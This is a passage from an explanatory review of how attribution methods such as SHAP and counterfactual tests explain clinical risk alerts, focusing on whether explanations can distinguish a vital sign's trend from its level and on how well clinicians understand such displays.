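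Pias and colleagues wanted to know whether the models raise an alarm, so their tests don't separate trend from level. In the 12 worsening records, the vital signs also spent many hours in the dangerous range, so a model that checks only levels could raise an alarm. To test whether a model responds to the trend, a developer would compare its output on each worsening record with its output on a steady record that ends at the same value.

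The study also shows how far edited records can be from real ones. The researchers compared datasets using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of values has to move to match another. The ordinary test patients were 12.4 from the training data, while the edited patients with several abnormal vital signs were 33.4 from it. Pias and colleagues accept that this larger distance partly explains the poor results, but they consider the failures unacceptable because real patients could arrive in such a condition.

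That position is reasonable for a safety test but less helpful for interpreting an alert, because a model's response to an extreme record may reveal little about how it reached its prediction for an ordinary patient. The 44% detection rate is also not an estimate for typical deteriorating patients, because the 12 worsening records came from only three patients and the researchers generated them by changing values in the direction that most increased the LSTM's error.

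### Testing an interpretation on many explanations

The other approach leaves real patients' records unchanged and examines their attributions. In their first paper on semantic match, Cinà and colleagues proposed checking whether all cases with a similar explanation fit the person's interpretation, and whether all cases that fit the interpretation have a similar explanation.

In *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023) turned this into a procedure with measurable results. The user writes the interpretation as "if condition A holds, the attribution behaves as B", then computes three quantities.

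1. Validity is the proportion of cases meeting condition A whose attributions behave as B.
2. Coherence is a measure of how similar the explanations are. The user picks a case that satisfies the hypothesis as a reference and finds the median distance between its attributions and those of the other cases. A small median means that most explanations resemble the reference.
3. Discrimination is a measure of whether these distances separate the cases that satisfy the hypothesis from those that don't. It is an AUC, here the probability that a case that satisfies the hypothesis is closer to the reference than one that doesn't.

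Validity alone can mislead because B usually has a cut-off. For example, if B requires an attribution of at least 0.3, a model whose attributions cluster just above 0.3 can have the same validity as one whose attributions spread up to 1, although their explanations differ considerably.

Cinà and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. The data had two continuous inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a yes-or-no input, x₃. A high x₁ made the outcome more likely when x₃ was 1 and less likely when x₃ was 0. They trained a random forest, which predicted the outcome with an AUC of 1.00, and explained its predictions with SHAP. Their hypothesis, which covered part of this interaction, was that the attribution of x₁ is positive when x₁ is negative and x₃ is 0.

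| Attributions used to measure distance | Median distance | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three inputs | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| x₁ and x₃ only | 0.09 | 0.92 |

With all three inputs, the explanations separated the cases that satisfied the hypothesis from those that didn't, but some were far from the reference. The researchers traced this to x₂, which is unrelated to the hypothesis. When they excluded x₂ from the distance calculation, the median distance fell by more than half. They concluded that the match was reasonable.

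The conclusion is probably right, since the researchers built the interaction into the data. But the lower median is weaker evidence than it seems, because leaving an input out of this kind of distance can never increase it. The AUC also fell slightly. There is no general standard for how small a median distance has to be, so a user who wants to believe the hypothesis still has some freedom in interpreting the result.

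The procedure can also produce evidence against a model. In another experiment, a neural network classified a red shape as big or small compared with the other shapes in a picture, and was right 91.5% of the time. Only the red shape and the largest and smallest shapes should have mattered, but together they tended to receive less than half of the total attribution. Cinà and colleagues concluded that the network was relying on spurious patterns.

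For heart rate, a developer could write two hypotheses:

- If the current heart rate is 65–75 and has fallen by at least 30 in six hours, the total attribution for heart rate is at least 0.5.
- If the current heart rate is 65–75 and has changed by less than 5 in six hours, the total attribution for heart rate is below 0.5.

With the single baseline patient used before, the total is 1 for every patient who triggers one of the invented rules and 0 for everyone else. Under Rule A, both hypotheses have a validity of 100%. Under Rule C, the first hypothesis remains at 100%, but the second has a validity of 0% because a steady heart rate of 70 also causes an alert. A developer who tested only the first hypothesis would conclude that the model reacts to falls, whichever of the two rules it followed.

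Rule B shows why one measure is not enough. Suppose 200 patients meet the condition of the first hypothesis, and 30 of them started below 100. Those 30 don't trigger Rule B, so the validity is 85%. But if the reference is a patient with an attribution of 1, the other 170 patients are at distance 0, so the median distance is 0 and coherence looks perfect. A developer would have to examine the 30 exceptions to find what they have in common.

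The main limitation is that the procedure tests attributions, so its results are only as faithful to the model as the attributions are. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge this, and they used only SHAP. Suppose a model uses only the current heart rate, and the software computes conditional Shapley values. These can assign credit to an unused input that is correlated with a used one. A large fall often leaves the heart rate low, so the trend may get a positive attribution in many patients. The hypothesis "if the heart rate has fallen by at least 30, the trend has a positive attribution" could then have a high validity, although the model never uses the trend. A developer could discover this with a counterfactual test, because changing the earlier heart rate would not change the output.

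### Audits with generated images

The most thorough tests of what medical models respond to have used images. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* examined models trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Heat maps of the images, called saliency maps, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the sources of the positive and negative images, so a model could use it to guess the diagnosis.

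Besides using the maps, the researchers transformed images with generative methods, edited some by hand, and tested the models on new datasets, where performance dropped, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The Allen School (2021) at the University of Washington, where the team works, says the models ignored clinically significant signs in favour of features such as text markers.

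A map can expose a model's reliance on an arrow because the arrow has its own location and is obviously irrelevant. Maps are less useful for a skin lesion, where colour, texture and pattern are all in the same place. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues tried three kinds of map on dermatology classifiers and learned little except that a classifier might be focusing on the lesion. They therefore developed an audit that combines generated counterfactuals with dermatologists' judgement, and later published it as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

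In one study, researchers audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two from publicly available smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained generative models to redraw a photograph in two versions, one that the classifier would classify as benign and one as malignant. They used 100 images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument for skin) and 92 ordinary photographs.

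Two board-certified dermatologists then looked at each pair independently, without knowing which classifier it came from or which version the classifier considered malignant. They said which image looked more like a melanoma and described how the two differed, at first in their own words. DeGrave and colleagues later grouped the common descriptions into a list to speed up the work, and counted how often each difference appeared and in which direction.

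Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. It generally made a malignant prediction more likely, as it would for a dermatologist. But the classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its hair, brown spots and texture. Pinker skin had opposite effects in different classifiers. Darker surrounding skin made malignant predictions more likely, which could disadvantage patients with dark skin. However, the generated images could not show whether skin tone or lighting caused this effect.

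The researchers checked the finding about pinkness with a counterfactual test. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images received more benign predictions from one classifier, DeepDerm, and more malignant ones from another, Scanoma. Both results agreed with the audit. The researchers could not test most of the other differences this way, because no reliable tool could change, for example, a lesion's pigment pattern without changing anything else. Numerical records are easier to test, since anyone can change a heart rate from 110 to 70.

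The generator can mislead experts about what a classifier uses. DeGrave and colleagues added a red dot to every melanoma image in a generator's training data. The classifier had never seen such a dot and was unlikely to depend on it, but the original version of their method changed the dot because it appeared with melanoma in the generator's training data. An expert would have concluded that the classifier used the dot. The researchers modified the method so that the generator left the dot unchanged.

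This audit uses clinical knowledge more safely than the proposal to have clinicians interpret a ranking. The generated images showed the dermatologists what changed a classifier's prediction, so they supplied the medical name for the change instead of guessing why the classifier had made the prediction. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that people may still overlook differences that have no name in dermatology. How often experts notice a difference also doesn't show how strongly it affects the classifier, because a subtle change can have a large effect.

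DeGrave and colleagues suggest that their way of questioning experts could also work for time series. Intensive-care clinicians could look at pairs of generated heart rate curves without knowing which curve in each pair had caused an alert. If they repeatedly wrote "falls faster" about pairs that ended at the same heart rate, this would be good evidence that the model uses the trend.

### Why testing belongs in development

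A single counterfactual test, such as replacing a patient's history with a steady 70 and recomputing the risk, would take a hospital's software very little time because the model only has to run once more. Most of the effort would go into choosing the edits, checking that they are realistic and repeating the test on enough patients.

The dermatology audit shows how much work a full investigation can take. It needed ten generative models, one for each combination of classifier and image type, and each took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor. Each dermatologist needed about 30 minutes for every 20 pairs, so reviewing 192 pairs for each of five classifiers would take about 24 hours. The researchers also needed the classifiers' internal weights, and some developers of other classifiers refused to provide theirs. Testing a model with simple edits to a patient's record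 requires less access, because the tester only has to submit records and see the outputs.

A clinician who has just received an alert can't do most of this work. They would have to decide which competing interpretations to test and judge whether the edited patient was realistic, while the real patient might be deteriorating. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* notes that even reading a finished counterfactual takes extra time and mental effort. The result would also apply only to that patient, since the model might use heart rate differently for the next.

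Developers can test the model on thousands of records and change it if the result is bad. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author of the dermatology audit, suggests that a classifier might associate hair with melanoma because many of the melanomas in its training images happened to be on hairy skin. She says an audit would give developers the chance to correct this. They would have to repeat the tests each time they retrained the model.

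## Can explanations be designed to separate trend from level?

An explanation can give a trend its own score if developers define the trend beforehand, either as a number, such as a slope, or as a named pattern, such as "decreasing heart rate". Clinicians then help decide what counts as a decrease before the model runs, so they don't have to guess afterwards whether a score refers to one. Two other designs explain the latest rise in risk or plot the scores over time. Both are relevant to questions that clinicians ask, but they mostly don't separate a trend from a level.

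### Level and trend as separate inputs

The three invented rules from earlier show how much effect a trend input can have. The patient's heart rate fell from 110 to 70 in six hours, while the baseline patient's stayed at 85.

| Rule for an alert | SHAP with two readings | SHAP with level and trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: fall of at least 30 | earlier 0.5, now 0.5 | level 0, trend 1 |
| B: at least 100 earlier and at most 75 now | earlier 0.5, now 0.5 | level 0.5, trend 0.5 |
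| C: at most 75 now | earlier 0, now 1 | level 1, trend 0 |

Rules A and B have the same explanation when the inputs are the two readings, but all three rules have different explanations when the inputs are level and trend. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model, because the software can calculate both readings from the level and the trend and pass them to the model. Some ambiguity remains, since a rule that requires both a fall of at least 30 and a current rate of at most 75 would get the same scores as Rule B.

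Real systems often summarize a measurement in several numbers, which may not include a trend. *Intelligent Prediction Platform for Sepsis Risk Based on Real-Time Dynamic Temporal Features* (2025) describes a model whose inputs are the mean, standard deviation and last value of each of eight bedside measurements, including heart rate, blood pressure and blood glucose, over the last three hours. The developers used data from 1,118 intensive-care patients, 550 of whom had sepsis. Their best model had an AUC of 0.76, and SHAP scored each of the 24 inputs separately.

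The standard deviation measures how much a value varied but not in which direction. A heart rate that goes 110, 90, 70 has the same standard deviation as one that goes 70, 90, 110. In the paper's example of a single patient, the variation in systolic blood pressure raised the predicted risk more than any other input. A clinician could conclude from this that unstable pressure raised the predicted risk, but not that falling pressure did.

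The mean and the last value together show direction, but their scores are hard to interpret. The same patient's diastolic pressure averaged 68.7 and ended at 75. The mean raised the predicted risk and the last value lowered it. The model could be responding to the two levels separately or to the rise, because a model that subtracts the mean from the last value and predicts lower risk when the pressure rises would produce the same signs.

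The paper says that this patient's explanation basically agrees with clinical intuition. But the patient's listed values include a systolic pressure of 15 and a diastolic pressure of 75, which can't both be right because systolic pressure is always higher. If the error is in the patient's record and not a misprint in the paper, the explanation treats an impossible blood pressure as a reason for lower risk.

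Adding a slope to such a list can make the scores less informative. Suppose a developer gives the weighted-sum model from earlier three inputs: the earlier heart rate, the current one and the trend. The trend always equals the current rate minus the earlier one, so the following formulas make identical predictions for every real patient:

| Formula the model might learn | Earlier | Now | Trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
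| 0.02 × earlier − 0.03 × now | +0.50 | +0.45 | 0 |
| −0.01 × now − 0.02 × trend | 0 | +0.15 | +0.80 |
| −0.01 × earlier − 0.03 × trend | −0.25 | 0 | +1.20 |

Training could produce any of these formulas or a mixture of them. The patient data give no basis for choosing between them, so the outcome depends on technical details, such as how strongly training discourages large weights. A trend score of 0 would therefore not mean the model ignores the fall, and a score of 1.20 would not mean it depends on the fall more than the other two versions do.

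The mean, last value and slope of one measurement contain overlapping information. If the measurement changes at a constant rate over three hours, its last value equals its mean plus 1.5 times its hourly slope, so any two of these numbers determine the third. Developers can reduce the problem by using one level and one trend per measurement and telling clinicians which ones they chose. Even then, the two are correlated, so a model can partly substitute one for the other.

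Explanation methods that account for dependence between readings may help, but the evidence is mixed. *DynSHAP* (2026) tested such a method on artificial data with two models that predict survival. The method was better than a simpler one at identifying inputs that depend on each other over time for one of the models, but not for the other.

### A trend input that doctors misread

*Interpretability of machine learning on the intensive care*, Ruhe's 2019 slides, shows that an input can represent a trend explicitly and still confuse readers. The software it describes predicted whether a patient who left intensive care would have to return within seven days. For hundreds of medical measurements, the developers computed the mean, minimum, maximum, standard deviation and number of measurements over the first day, the last day and the whole stay.

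Twenty-five intensive-care doctors tested the software. The first version listed the five inputs with the largest SHAP scores for each patient. One of these was the change, from the first day to the last, in how many times staff measured MCV, the average size of the patient's red blood cells. In the slides, the resulting question is "So, I should measure MCV more often…?"

This input was clearly a trend, not the level of MCV. But the trend was in how often staff measured MCV, so it probably reflected how closely they were watching the patient. The question treats the input as a cause of readmission that a doctor could change. Measuring MCV more often might well have changed the model's output, but it would not have helped the patient.

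Ruhe also reports that doctors found some of the top five inputs clinically irrelevant, thought the developers had built the inputs in too complex a way, and had trouble relating a summary number to the patient. In the second version, the developers removed the irrelevant and overly complex inputs, listed ten inputs instead of five, gave more context for each value, and added a warning that the scores don't show causes. They also planned a third version that would plot an important measurement over the stay and compare it with the average for discharged patients.

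These are sensible changes, but simplifying the inputs can conflict with separating trend from level. "Maximum oxygen saturation during the stay" is easier to understand than "difference between the first-day and last-day means", but only the second describes a change. Also, if developers remove an input from the screen but not from the model, doctors can no longer see that the model still uses it.

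### Named states and trends

Instead of giving a model a slope in beats per hour, developers can give it the kind of description that a clinician would write in the notes. Shahar, in *A framework for knowledge-based temporal abstraction*, published in 1997, set out a formal scheme for doing this. It turns a series of measurements into statements that hold over a period of time, and its basic types include these three:

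- A state classifies the value, for example "low".
- A gradient gives the direction of change, for example "decreasing".
- A rate gives the speed of change, for example "fast".

A platelet count can therefore be low, decreasing and fast-changing at the same time, and the scheme records these as three separate facts. Experts provide the definitions, including the cut-offs for each state, the smallest change that counts as significant and how long a value stays valid without a new measurement.

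The definitions can also depend on context. In one of Shahar's examples, a dose of insulin changes which blood glucose values count as low, from perhaps half an hour after the dose until as much as eight hours after it. An expert could write a similar definition for beta-blockers, so that the software labels a heart rate of 70 differently in a patient who has just received one. If the record included the dose, the model's input for the patient in the earlier example would then already account for the drug's effect.

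*INTERVenE* (Oded and Shahar, 2026) used this scheme to prepare the inputs for a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer processes a sequence of units called tokens. *INTERVenE* represents each state or trend as two tokens, one for its start and one for its end, so a patient's stay becomes a series of events such as "high glucose begins" and "decreasing glucose ends".

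The software assigns the trend labels by a fixed rule. At each measurement, it fits a straight line to the readings in a preceding time window and multiplies the slope by the window's length to estimate the total change. For glucose, an estimated rise of at least 40 mg/dL is labeled "increasing", a fall of at least 40 mg/dL "decreasing", and anything in between "steady". A clinician who sees a score for "decreasing glucose" can look up how that trend is defined.

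Oded and Shahar used data from 57,078 hospital admissions of adults with diabetes, 39,954 for training and the rest for validation and testing. The models used the first 48 hours of each stay to predict six outcomes, including death, kidney injury and very low blood glucose, up to the end of the second week. They then computed a signed attribution for each token, based on how sensitive the predicted risk was to it, and averaged the attributions for death over 300 patients. The token that raised the predicted risk of death most was a state, severely low albumin (a blood protein). Among the trends, increasing bicarbonate raised the risk and a decreasing liver enzyme lowered it.

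The names did not make the predictions worse. The main model scored 0.672 on the area under the precision-recall curve, an accuracy measure suited to rare outcomes, while the best competitor using raw readings scored 0.627. The models differ in many ways, so a second comparison is more informative. When the researchers replaced the clinical cut-offs with statistical ones, accuracy stayed about the same, at 0.676, although errors in predicting length of stay grew from 44.4 to 47.6 hours. The clinical definitions therefore mainly make the scores easier to read.

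The definitions take a lot of work to write. The diabetes version needed 159, which produced 506 named concepts, and experts would have to write new definitions for another disease. A measurement without a definition never reaches the part of the model that uses states and trends.

The labels can also hide differences. Glucose values of 260 and 300 both count as severely high, and the trend labels give a direction but no speed. The software also uses "steady" when it has too few readings to fit a line, so the label doesn't always mean that the value stayed the same. To test the effect of missing readings, Oded and Shahar deleted 10% of the readings at random in a sample of 500 admissions. The new trend labels agreed with the originals for about 86% of the time they covered, compared with 94% for the state labels.

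A model can also detect a trend without using the trend token. If "high heart rate" ends and "low heart rate" begins soon after, the heart rate has fallen, and a transformer can learn this from the two states. Its response to the fall would then appear in the scores for the states. A score near zero for "decreasing heart rate" is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't respond to falls, although a large score is good evidence that it does, as long as the attribution is faithful.

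That condition matters because the main support for the attributions so far is that they make clinical sense. Oded and Shahar call the analysis exploratory and say that the scores don't fully account for any single prediction. They also haven't checked whether retraining the model from a different random start would change the scores.

### Explaining a rise in risk

A clinician who gets an alert often wants to know what has changed since the last visit. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) argues that an explanation should answer this question, because many hospital patients are always at high risk and a clinician can do more about a recent rise. One of the paper's example rules triggers an alert when the predicted risk of death has increased by at least half and is now above 20%.

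Their main method changes the baseline. The new baseline keeps the patient's readings up to the clinician's last visit and replaces every later reading with the last one from before the visit. Suppose a patient's temperature was 99°F at noon, 100.1 at 1 pm, 100.2 at 2 pm and 100.9 at 3 pm, and the clinician visited at 1:30. The baseline is then 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes on the path from this baseline to the real readings.

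Following the whole path matters if the model's output changes sharply at some point. For a patient with a temperature of 102°F, a slightly higher or lower value may not affect the predicted risk. But if the temperature was 98°F at the last visit, the path between the two values crosses the usual fever threshold of 100.4°F, where the predicted risk may jump.

The baseline also keeps the measurement times and replaces only the results. This removes one of the ambiguities described earlier, because a repeated lactate test isn't assigned importance just for having taken place.

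Hardt and colleagues also tried a simpler method. The model updates its risk estimate whenever a new measurement arrives, so the method credits each jump in risk to that measurement. The jumps add up exactly to the total change, but they are noisy, so the researchers retrained the model with a penalty for large jumps. This explanation therefore requires changing the model itself.

Medical students and an intensive-care doctor judged how useful the explanations were, but their judgements can't show whether the explanations were faithful. Hardt and colleagues used one model to produce the alerts and others to produce the explanations, and they acknowledge that the explanations may not be faithful to the alerts.

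### DeltaSHAP

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, apply Shapley values to the newest measurements only. They give the example of a 40% risk of sepsis, which is good news if the risk was 70% before and bad news if it was 10%. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on the recent record, then run it again with each of the newest measurements replaced by the previous value of the same measurement. The difference between the two outputs is the change to explain.
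2. Divide this change among the newest measurements by the Shapley rule, using 25 random orders instead of every possible order.
3. Rescale the resulting scores so that they add up to the total change.

The method works with any model and takes about 0.02 seconds per prediction. (The last step seems unnecessary, since the scores from each order already add up to the total, and leaving it out hardly changed the test results.)

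Kim and colleagues tested DeltaSHAP on neural networks that predict deterioration within 24 hours and sepsis within 12, each with data from about 40,000 intensive-care stays. Like Fan and colleagues, they removed the inputs with the largest attributions and, separately, those with the smallest, in this case a quarter of the newest measurements each time. To remove a measurement, they put the previous value in its place. In the deterioration task, the average changes, in hundredths of a percentage point of risk, included these:

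| Method | Largest attributions removed (higher is better) | Smallest attributions removed (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeltaSHAP | 22.6 | 3.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.5 | 14.5 |
| LIME | 8.2 | 21.6 |
| GradSHAP (a version of SHAP that uses slopes) | 6.2 | 19.7 |
| DeltaSHAP with zeros in place of previous values | 8.5 | 18.9 |

DeltaSHAP's 22.6 is 62% better than the next-best result, but the last row suggests that this is partly because DeltaSHAP and the test both fill in previous values, DeltaSHAP to compute its scores and the test to check them. When the researchers had DeltaSHAP fill in zeros instead but left the test the same, it did worse than six of its eight competitors on the first measure. Previous values are still a reasonable choice, since hospital software often fills gaps this way. In the sepsis task, DeltaSHAP's lead on the first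 measure was only about 13%.

### Whether a change in risk reveals a trend

The change in a patient's risk differs from the model's response to a change in heart rate. For the patient whose heart rate fell from 110 to 70, DeltaSHAP compares the real record with one in which the heart rate stayed at 110. Rules A, B and C all give an alert for the real record and none for the other, so the display shows "heart rate +1" under all three. In each case the new reading caused the alert, but under Rule C it did so because 70 is low, and a heart rate that had been 70 all day would also have caused an alert.

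With the weighted-sum model, the new reading gets a score of +1.20, of which 0.40 comes from the lower level and 0.80 from the fall. DeltaSHAP doesn't separate the two.

The DeltaSHAP case studies show how easily a reader can confuse trend with level. In one, a patient's oxygen saturation dropped from 92% to 60%, and DeltaSHAP gave oxygen saturation a large score. Kim and colleagues consider this clinically valid because values below 70% are dangerous, which is a reason based on level. In another, they refer to the trend instead, describing sharp declines in blood pressure as major contributors. DeltaSHAP calculates both scores in the same way, and neither score shows whether the model responded to the level or the trend.

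DeltaSHAP can also miss a change in risk that comes from older readings. Suppose that six hours later the patient's heart rate is still 70, which ends the alert under Rule A. The newest reading equals the previous one, so replacing it with the previous one changes nothing, and DeltaSHAP gives heart rate a score of 0. The clinician sees the alert disappear without an explanation. Hardt and colleagues' simpler method would attribute the drop to heart rate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that DeltaSHAP may miss delayed effects of earlier measurements.

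### Displays that show the scores over time

Clinicians have asked for explanations that show time more clearly. For example, cardiovascular professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* wanted a more dynamic view of measurements over time alongside SHAP scores. Developers can add this view without changing the model or the attribution method.

*Explainable AI visualisations for ICU intubation risk* summarizes a 2026 study in which Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues compared three such displays. Their model predicts whether a patient will need a breathing tube within the next hour. It uses hourly values of ten measurements that clinicians chose, and its AUC was 0.94. The displays were a force plot of the scores that raise or lower the risk, a bar chart of importance over time, and a heat map that combines each hour's measurement with its SHAP score.

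The researchers recruited clinicians through an online survey platform and kept 206 of 217 responses. Participants answered seven multiple-choice questions about what the displays showed, rated how useful and easy to use the displays were, and chose a favourite.

| Display | Preferred by | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat map | 55% | 76% |
| Force plot | 30% | 92% |
| Bar chart | 15% | 90% |

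The heat map was the most popular display and got the highest ratings for usefulness and ease of use, but participants understood it least well. The questions may partly explain the gap in comprehension. The overall average of 78% is close to the heat map's result, so the researchers evidently didn't divide the questions evenly among the displays, and some questions may have been harder than others. Participants also saw the displays only briefly and might do better with practice.

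Neither result measures how faithful the explanations are to the model. All three displays draw on SHAP values for the same model, so a clinician's preference for one isn't evidence that its scores describe the model better. Clinicians might have preferred the same display even if the scores had been wrong.

Like other displays that keep every time step, the heat map could distinguish Rule C from the other two rules, but not Rule A from Rule B. The study's summary says the explanations showed how "extreme or rising values" contributed to high predicted risk, which leaves open whether they contributed because they were extreme or because they were rising.

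### Comparing and combining the designs

| Design | What it resolves | Cost | What stays ambiguous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One level and one trend per measurement | Whether the credit goes to the level or the trend, as the developer defined them | Low, and often no retraining | The split depends on which level the developer chose |
| Named states and trends | The same, with clinical names and known cut-offs | Experts must write many definitions; no clear loss of accuracy in INTERVenE | Differences within a label; trends that the model infers from states |
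| Explaining a rise in risk | Which new measurement moved the risk | Low for DeltaSHAP; retraining for the smoothed version of the jump method | Trend or level; effects of older readings |
| Scores displayed over time | When a measurement counted | More for the clinician to read | Whether the model compared the readings with each other |

Developers could combine the first design, which separates trend from level, with the third, which answers the question clinicians ask at the bedside. The software would compare the patient with their own state at the last visit, using level and trend as the inputs. For the patient whose heart rate fell from 110 to 70, the comparison would start from a steady 110. Rule A would give "trend +1", Rule C would give "level +1", and Rule B would give 0.5 to each. The weighted sum would give 0.40 to the level and 0.80 to the trend.

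This calculation still relies on invented patient records. To change only the trend, the software has to create a record in which the heart rate fell from 150 to 110, and a real model may respond oddly to such a record. A developer who wants to label a score "trend" on a hospital's screens should therefore first check the label with counterfactual tests on many patients' records.

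## Do clinicians understand attributions, and what do they want from them?

Clinicians can usually tell from a SHAP display which inputs raised a predicted risk and which lowered it, and most prefer SHAP to other explanations. There is far less evidence that they can tell which aspect of an input the model responded to. When researchers ask what is missing, clinicians ask for trends, normal ranges and short displays. These requests are sensible, but some could make a wrong interpretation easier to believe.

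Few developers ask whether clinicians understand attributions or what they want from them. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a systematic review of sepsis models, counts 64 studies that reported explanations, most often SHAP. Few of these studies connected the explanations with what clinicians did.

### What clinicians got right in the sepsis study

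The best comprehension result comes from Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*. They showed 15 nurses and 15 doctors or other providers a sepsis tool's screen, with and without SHAP values, using real patient data. Participants completed eight assessments each and interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of the 240 (98%). All 30 preferred the screen with SHAP values.

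The study's abstract doesn't define a correct interpretation, so it helps to look at what the tool displays. The tool is almost certainly the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA authorized in April 2024. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* page reproduces the FDA's summary, including an example screen for a patient who scores 92 out of 100. The screen lists seven inputs under "Parameters Increasing Risk of Sepsis", such as a breathing rate of 63 and a systolic blood pressure of 77, and four inputs that decrease the risk under another heading. Each input has one value and the time when staff collected it.

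If participants had to say whether an input raised or lowered the score, guessing would have got about half the answers right, so 98% is good evidence that clinicians can read this display. But they didn't have to tell a trend from a level, because the model takes a single value for each of its inputs, of which there are at most 22, and gives a one-time result. The blood pressure of 77 could only have raised the score as a level, since the model has no earlier reading to compare it with. The result therefore can't be extended to systems such as circEWS, which use a measurement's history.

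The abstract also doesn't indicate that participants had to distinguish what influenced the model's score from what causes disease, and the screen's wording blurs the two. A SHAP value describes a change in the score, but the heading refers to the risk of sepsis itself. The example patient's high sodium, 150 mmol/L, is listed among the inputs that increase the risk. A clinician could correctly say that sodium raised the score and still believe that lowering the sodium would protect the patient.

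The patient's white blood cell count is 11.5, slightly above the usual normal range. Doctors often take a raised count as a sign of infection, but the screen lists it as decreasing the risk. The likely explanation is the baseline, the average score of 2,366 training patients. Doctors had ordered a blood culture for all of them, so many probably had higher counts. A participant who said "the white cell count lowered the score" would be right, even if they thought that the model treats 11.5 as normal or a raised count as protective.

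In its authorization order, the FDA (2024) lists "incorrect interpretation of device results" as a risk and requires makers of such tools to show that users can interpret the results correctly in their workplace. The order doesn't mention explanations separately. A later paper on the tool, *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, describes the clinical interpretability of its SHAP values as "separately validated". If this refers to the study of 30 clinicians, the claim is fair if it means that clinicians can read the display, but too strong if it means that they understand why an input counted.

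### What a harder test would ask

A more demanding test would include questions that the display can't answer:

| Question | Correct answer | Skill tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the white cell count raise or lower the score? | It lowered it | Reading the display |
| Compared with whom? | The average training patient | Knowing the baseline |
| Would lowering the sodium reduce the risk of sepsis? | The display can't show this | Telling a reason from a cause |
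| Heart rate fell from 110 to 70 and the display shows "heart rate +1". Did the model react to the fall? | The display can't show this | Telling a trend from a level |

Participants would need "can't tell" as an option. The test would also need some displays with enough information to answer the last question, such as one with separate scores for level and trend. Otherwise, a participant could do well by always choosing "can't tell."

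Asking clinicians whether they understand attributions is a poor substitute for testing their understanding. In all 240 assessments in the sepsis study, including the five in which they misinterpreted the SHAP values, participants said the values had improved their understanding of how the algorithm produced its result.

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports a similar gap in interviews with 15 cardiovascular professionals. Fourteen said SHAP helped them understand the prediction, but seven were confused at some point about what the values meant. One cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". A short explanation cleared up the problems with labels and units. The participants had already had a brief introduction, so more confusion is likely in a hospital that installs such a display without training.

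### Why clinicians like SHAP

The cardiovascular study compared three explanations of one prediction about heart failure: SHAP, counterfactuals, and an "anchor", which is an if-then rule stating conditions that are enough to produce the prediction. The interviews lasted 27 to 43 minutes. Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first, mostly because the coloured bars gave them a quick overview. Some participants misread the counterfactuals as successive steps when they were separate alternatives.

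Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, surveyed ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, five from infectious diseases and five from emergency medicine. After a training video, each clinician judged ten real COVID-19 patients for whom a model had recommended hospital or home care. For each patient they saw three explanations:

- SHAP scores.
- A small decision tree from AraucanaXAI, which generates artificial patients similar to the real one and fits a tree to the model's predictions for them.
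- A Bayesian network, a separate model that people can inspect directly because it lays out how the variables depend on one another.

Infectious-disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of their judgements, and emergency doctors preferred it in 44% of theirs. The emergency doctors preferred AraucanaXAI in 36%, and one of them said that its trees resembled their mental flowcharts. When two clinicians rated the same explanations, their agreement was never even moderate, so a hospital can't assume that one display will suit everyone.

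Two of the clinicians, who thought aloud while they worked, spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP explanation and more than 30 on each tree. Bergomi and colleagues attribute the difference to SHAP's simplicity. But part of it may come from having less to check, because SHAP scores lack the cut-offs that a doctor can check and dispute in a tree.

The researchers also checked the explanations' fidelity, meaning whether each one matched the model's prediction of hospital or home. SHAP passed in all 50 cases and AraucanaXAI in 48. SHAP was almost certain to pass because its scores add up to the model's prediction by construction. The check doesn't show whether the method divided credit among the features usefully, or whether clinicians understood the scores.

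*Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) found some suspicion of simple scores. The study interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, from fields including general practice, oncology and surgery, for about half an hour each. They discussed SHAP, counterfactuals and weighted rules using a toy example. According to the summary in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, the clinicians found SHAP the easiest to interpret. Counterfactuals offered more insight but took more effort, and rules resembled clinical reasoning but seemed less suitable for complex cases. Röber and colleagues add that importance scores may become "unbelievable" because they are so simple. This reaction could be useful, since a clinician who finds a score too simple may ask what it leaves out.

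### Trends and normal ranges

The cardiovascular professionals also wanted to know whether each laboratory value was normal and how it had changed. One cardiologist said that for several measurements "the trajectory matters more than a single value". Another said that he would learn little from a risk of 83%, but would call the patient immediately if he knew the risk had risen tenfold.

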